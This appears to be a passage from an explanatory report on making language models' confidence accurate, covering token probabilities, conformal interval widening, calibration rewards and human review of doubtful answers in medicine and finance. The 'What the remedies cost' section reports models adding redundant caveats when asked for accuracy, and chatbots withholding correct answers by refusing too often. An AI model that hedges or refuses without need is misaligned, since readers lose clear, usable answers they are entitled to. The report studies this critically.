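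A doctor can check a summary of one trial by comparing the patients, dose, comparator, duration and outcomes it describes with those in the abstract. This uses up some of the time the summary saved, so it makes most sense when the doctor is about to act on the finding.

A more elaborate system isn't always better. The pilot study *CalBrief* (2026) used a structured process to decide how strongly the evidence supported each of 96 conclusions. The process was too conservative, and the same models did better when the researchers asked them directly how strong the support was.

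Peters and Chin-Yee also want developers to test their models for overgeneralisation, using the method from their study. Neither they nor Singha Roy and colleagues tested whether training or selecting models based on an overgeneralisation score improves the models' summaries.

Developers would need to choose the score carefully. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* reports a test on documents that explain specialists' recommendations to cancer patients. A prompt that guided the writing style improved automatic scores for wording and readability. But experts found critical errors in 10 of the 25 documents it produced, compared with 5 of 25 from a plain prompt. The samples are too small to show that the style prompt caused more errors, but its documents scored better on the automatic measures despite the errors.

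### Finding a better measure of confidence

Token probabilities can help identify doubtful answers that a model's stated confidence doesn't reveal. *Token Probabilities to Mitigate Large Language Models Overconfidence in Answering Medical Questions* (Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on 2,522 US medical licensing questions. Each model gave the letter of its answer and a confidence rating, and the researchers recorded the probability of the token for that letter.

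For every model, token probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones better than stated confidence did. For GPT-4o, the most accurate model, the AUROC was 0.87 for token probabilities and 0.70 for stated confidence. Its Brier scores barely differed, at 0.09 for token probabilities and 0.10 for stated confidence.

These are older models, and they answered without writing out any reasoning first, which can distort token probabilities. Bentegeac and colleagues left out Claude and Gemini because their APIs didn't provide the probabilities at the time. Ordinary chat products don't show token probabilities either.

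Measuring agreement between samples doesn't need such access, but the evidence that it helps is mixed. Xu and colleagues combined the agreement between three samples with the model's stated confidence. In all three models they tested, this gave a higher calibration error (ECE) than stated confidence alone. They report using a temperature of 0. If that included the repeated samples, the answers would have hardly varied, and the test would have been unfair to the method.

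Shrivastava (2025), in *Language Models Prefer What They Know*, asked models which of two questions they were more confident of answering correctly, and turned many of these comparisons into a confidence score for each question. Across five models and 14 sets of questions, the test measured accuracy when a model answers only the questions it is surest of. On average, these scores did better than direct confidence ratings by 3.5% and better than agreement between a model's repeated answers by 1.7%, so agreement also did slightly better than direct ratings.

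Xu and colleagues had more success when they used a separate prompt to ask a model to estimate its score on ten questions before it answered them. The table gives the average expected calibration error (ECE), in percentage points, across nine sets of science questions. The paper swaps the averages for Claude and GPT-4o, so the averages in the table are calculated from its results for each set.

| Model | Confidence given with the answer | Three samples | Confidence before the answer |
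|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 34.4 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 40.4 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 29.0 | 13.2 |

The method helped mostly on hard questions, and it made confidence too low on some easy ones. Chat users can use it by asking for the estimate in one chat and the answers in another. But one estimate covers all ten questions, so it doesn't show which answers to check.

### Widening intervals until they are accurate

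For numerical estimates, a developer can correct the model's intervals without changing the model. Epstein and colleagues used conformal adjustment, which requires a set of similar questions with known answers. For each of these questions, with an interval from L to U and a true answer y, the developer calculates

s = max(L − y, y − U).

This is how far the answer lies outside the interval, and it is negative if the answer is inside. The developer sorts the n values of s from smallest to largest and takes the one in position

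k = (1 − α)(n + 1), rounded up,

where α is the permitted error rate. Every new interval is then extended by that value at both ends. With 99 known answers and a target of 90%, k is 90. If the 90th value is 2, an interval from 10 to 12 becomes 8 to 14. For the pennies question, the wider interval would contain the correct exponent, 13.

In Epstein and colleagues' tests, the adjustment raised the coverage of 99% intervals from about 65% to about 99%. The average Winkler score, which penalises wide intervals and those that miss the true value, fell from 293 to 119.

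The method works only if new questions resemble the known ones. In finance, an adjustment based on calm months could fail in a market crash. The method also guarantees coverage only on average. Every interval widens by the same amount, so intervals for hard questions can remain too narrow while those for easy ones become needlessly wide. A 99% interval requires at least 99 known answers, because k would otherwise be larger than n.

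A developer who has no known answers could build the intervals from token probabilities. For GPT-4o mini, this improved the Winkler score from 238 to 191 for 99% intervals but worsened it from 28 to 33 for 90% intervals.

### Rewarding accurate confidence

Developers can also train a model to state its confidence more accurately. In a reinforcement learning method called RLCR,

reward = z − (c − z)²,

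where c is the stated confidence and z is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The subtracted term is the squared error from the Brier score. A model with a 60% chance of being right therefore earns more on average by stating 60% (0.36) than by stating 90% (0.27).

Wang and colleagues used RLCR to train Qwen3 8B on mathematics questions. Because the model almost never stated low confidence, they also tried an earlier training stage, CalibSFT, to teach it to use the whole scale. They sampled 50 answers to each question and gave each answer a target confidence:

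target = ½ × (share of the 50 answers that are right) + ½ × z.

If the model solved a question in 30 of 50 attempts, the target confidence was 80% for its right answers and 30% for its wrong ones. The model learned from equal numbers of answers at each target, but it learned the reasoning only from the right answers.

| Further training of Qwen3 8B | ECE, mathematics | ECE, other tasks | AUROC, mathematics | AUROC, other tasks |
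|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.4 points | 46.9 points | 0.72 | 0.66 |
| Reward for right answers only | 31.5 points | 51.5 points | 0.73 | 0.64 |
| RLCR | 14.5 points | 31.2 points | 0.82 | 0.69 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 8.6 points | 18.2 points | 0.86 | 0.71 |

RLCR helped much less on tasks unlike its training questions, where ECE remained above 30 points. Between an easier and a harder set of mathematics questions, the model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%. Another reward method, C3RL, left ECE on tasks unlike its training questions at 48.0 points, slightly worse than with no further training.

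CalibSFT improved the results of all five reward methods that Wang and colleagues tried, but they tested it only on small models. The training also needs questions whose answers a program can grade, so it is harder to use for research summaries or treatment plans.

### Passing doubtful answers to a person

A model's confidence figures can be useful without being perfect if they help people decide which answers to check. Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers. It states at least 90% confidence in 800, of which 40 are wrong, and lower confidence in the other 200, of which 80 are wrong.

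| Stated confidence | Answers | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or more | 800 | 760 | 40 |
| Below 90% | 200 | 120 | 80 |

If a person reviews the 200 less confident answers, the number of unreviewed errors falls from 120 to 40. Of the 200 answers the reviewer has to read, 120 are correct.

Overconfidence undermines this arrangement. Suppose the model becomes more confident without becoming more accurate, and its confidence in 150 of the 200 doubtful answers rises above 90%. If 40% of those 150 are wrong, 60 more errors go unreviewed, bringing the total from 40 to 100. The reviewer then sees only 50 answers.

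Raising the threshold can solve the problem only if the doubtful answers still have lower confidence than the rest. If right and wrong answers have the same confidence, reviewing 200 answers would catch about 24 of the 120 errors, no more than reviewing 200 chosen at random.

Bentegeac and colleagues' results for GPT-4o show how much the choice of confidence measure can matter. The table is calculated from their published rates, using each measure's best threshold for separating right answers from wrong ones.

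| | Stated confidence | Token probability |
|---|---|---|
| Answers sent for review | 38% | 28% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 87% |
| Accuracy of unreviewed answers | 95% | 98% |

With token probabilities, a reviewer would read fewer answers and catch more errors. The researchers chose the thresholds using the same questions they tested them on, so results on new questions would probably be slightly worse. The best threshold for token probability rounded to 100%, so a hospital that chose 90% would have missed many of the errors.

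### What the remedies cost

Asking a model to be careful can make it add uninformative caveats. In *Defensive Writing in GPT Models*, Liao, Huang and colleagues (2026) had 12 models revise paragraphs from 20 computer science papers. When asked only to polish the text, the models added almost no unsupported qualifications. When asked to make it scientifically accurate or able to withstand peer review, recent GPT models added many, and GPT-6 Astra added the most. Astra added fewer when asked to make each claim as strong as the evidence warranted.

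Two doctoral students checked 60 of the added qualifications against the full papers. They agreed that 36 were redundant, 16 were warranted and 3 were wrong. But when GPT-6 Astra withdrew a claim, it was usually right to. Of the 18 changes that both students called retractions, they agreed that 13 were warranted and one was unnecessary.

Four other doctoral students rated the cautious versions 5.05 out of 7 for ease of reading, compared with 5.75 for the polished versions. Language models acting as reviewers gave lower scores when Liao and colleagues removed the caveats. A developer who used such reviewers to guide training could therefore make a model hedge more without making it more accurate. Lay readers may take little notice of the extra hedges, since hedging only slightly narrowed their interpretations of research claims.

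Refusing too often is also a problem. If no one is available to review answers, a chatbot that withholds the 200 doubtful answers in the example avoids 80 errors but also withholds 120 correct answers. Even with a reviewer, a stricter threshold soon requires much more work for each additional error found, because the reviewer finds two errors in every five doubtful answers but only one in every 20 of the others.

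Review also fails if the reviewer defers to the model. If d is the share of wrong answers that the reviewer corrects and f is the share of right answers that the reviewer spoils, the number of errors left in the example is

40 + 80 × (1 − d) + 120 × f.

Without any review, 120 errors remain, and a perfect reviewer would leave 40. A reviewer who did as well as the most experienced radiologists in the mammogram experiment (d = 0.455, f = 0.177) would leave about 105, not much better than no review. One who did as well as the inexperienced radiologists (d = 0.198, f = 0.203) would leave about 129. Reading mammograms is a different task, so these numbers only illustrate how a review can make results worse.

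### What hospitals and financial firms could require

A hospital could reasonably require a supplier to report calibration for each specialty in which staff will use the model, because an average across specialties can hide overconfidence in one. For each specialty, the supplier should report accuracy, signed overconfidence, the share of answers above the review threshold that are wrong, and the number of answers tested. To estimate a 5% error rate to within about 2 percentage points, the supplier would need around 460 answers above the threshold in that specialty.

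The test should use the model version and the kind of questions that the hospital's staff will use. If doctors will type questions in their own words, multiple-choice results aren't enough. The supplier should repeat the test whenever it changes the model.

A financial firm could ask for separate results for each task, such as finding figures in company reports, forecasting and giving advice. For forecasts, it should check how often the outcome falls within the model's forecast intervals in both calm and turbulent markets. It should also limit the size of each trade regardless of the model's confidence, and record the stated confidence with each order so that staff can compare it with the result.

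Healthcare and financial organisations could have staff check a sample of summaries against the sources and record how often the model broadens a claim or drops an important qualifier. Linking each claim to its supporting passage would make these checks faster, though staff would still need to look for limits stated elsewhere in the document.

The organisation should also test its reviewers. It could mix answers with known errors into their normal work, then count how many of these they correct and how many right answers they change. These counts give d and f in the formula above, and the organisation could use them to judge whether the review reduces errors enough to justify its cost.
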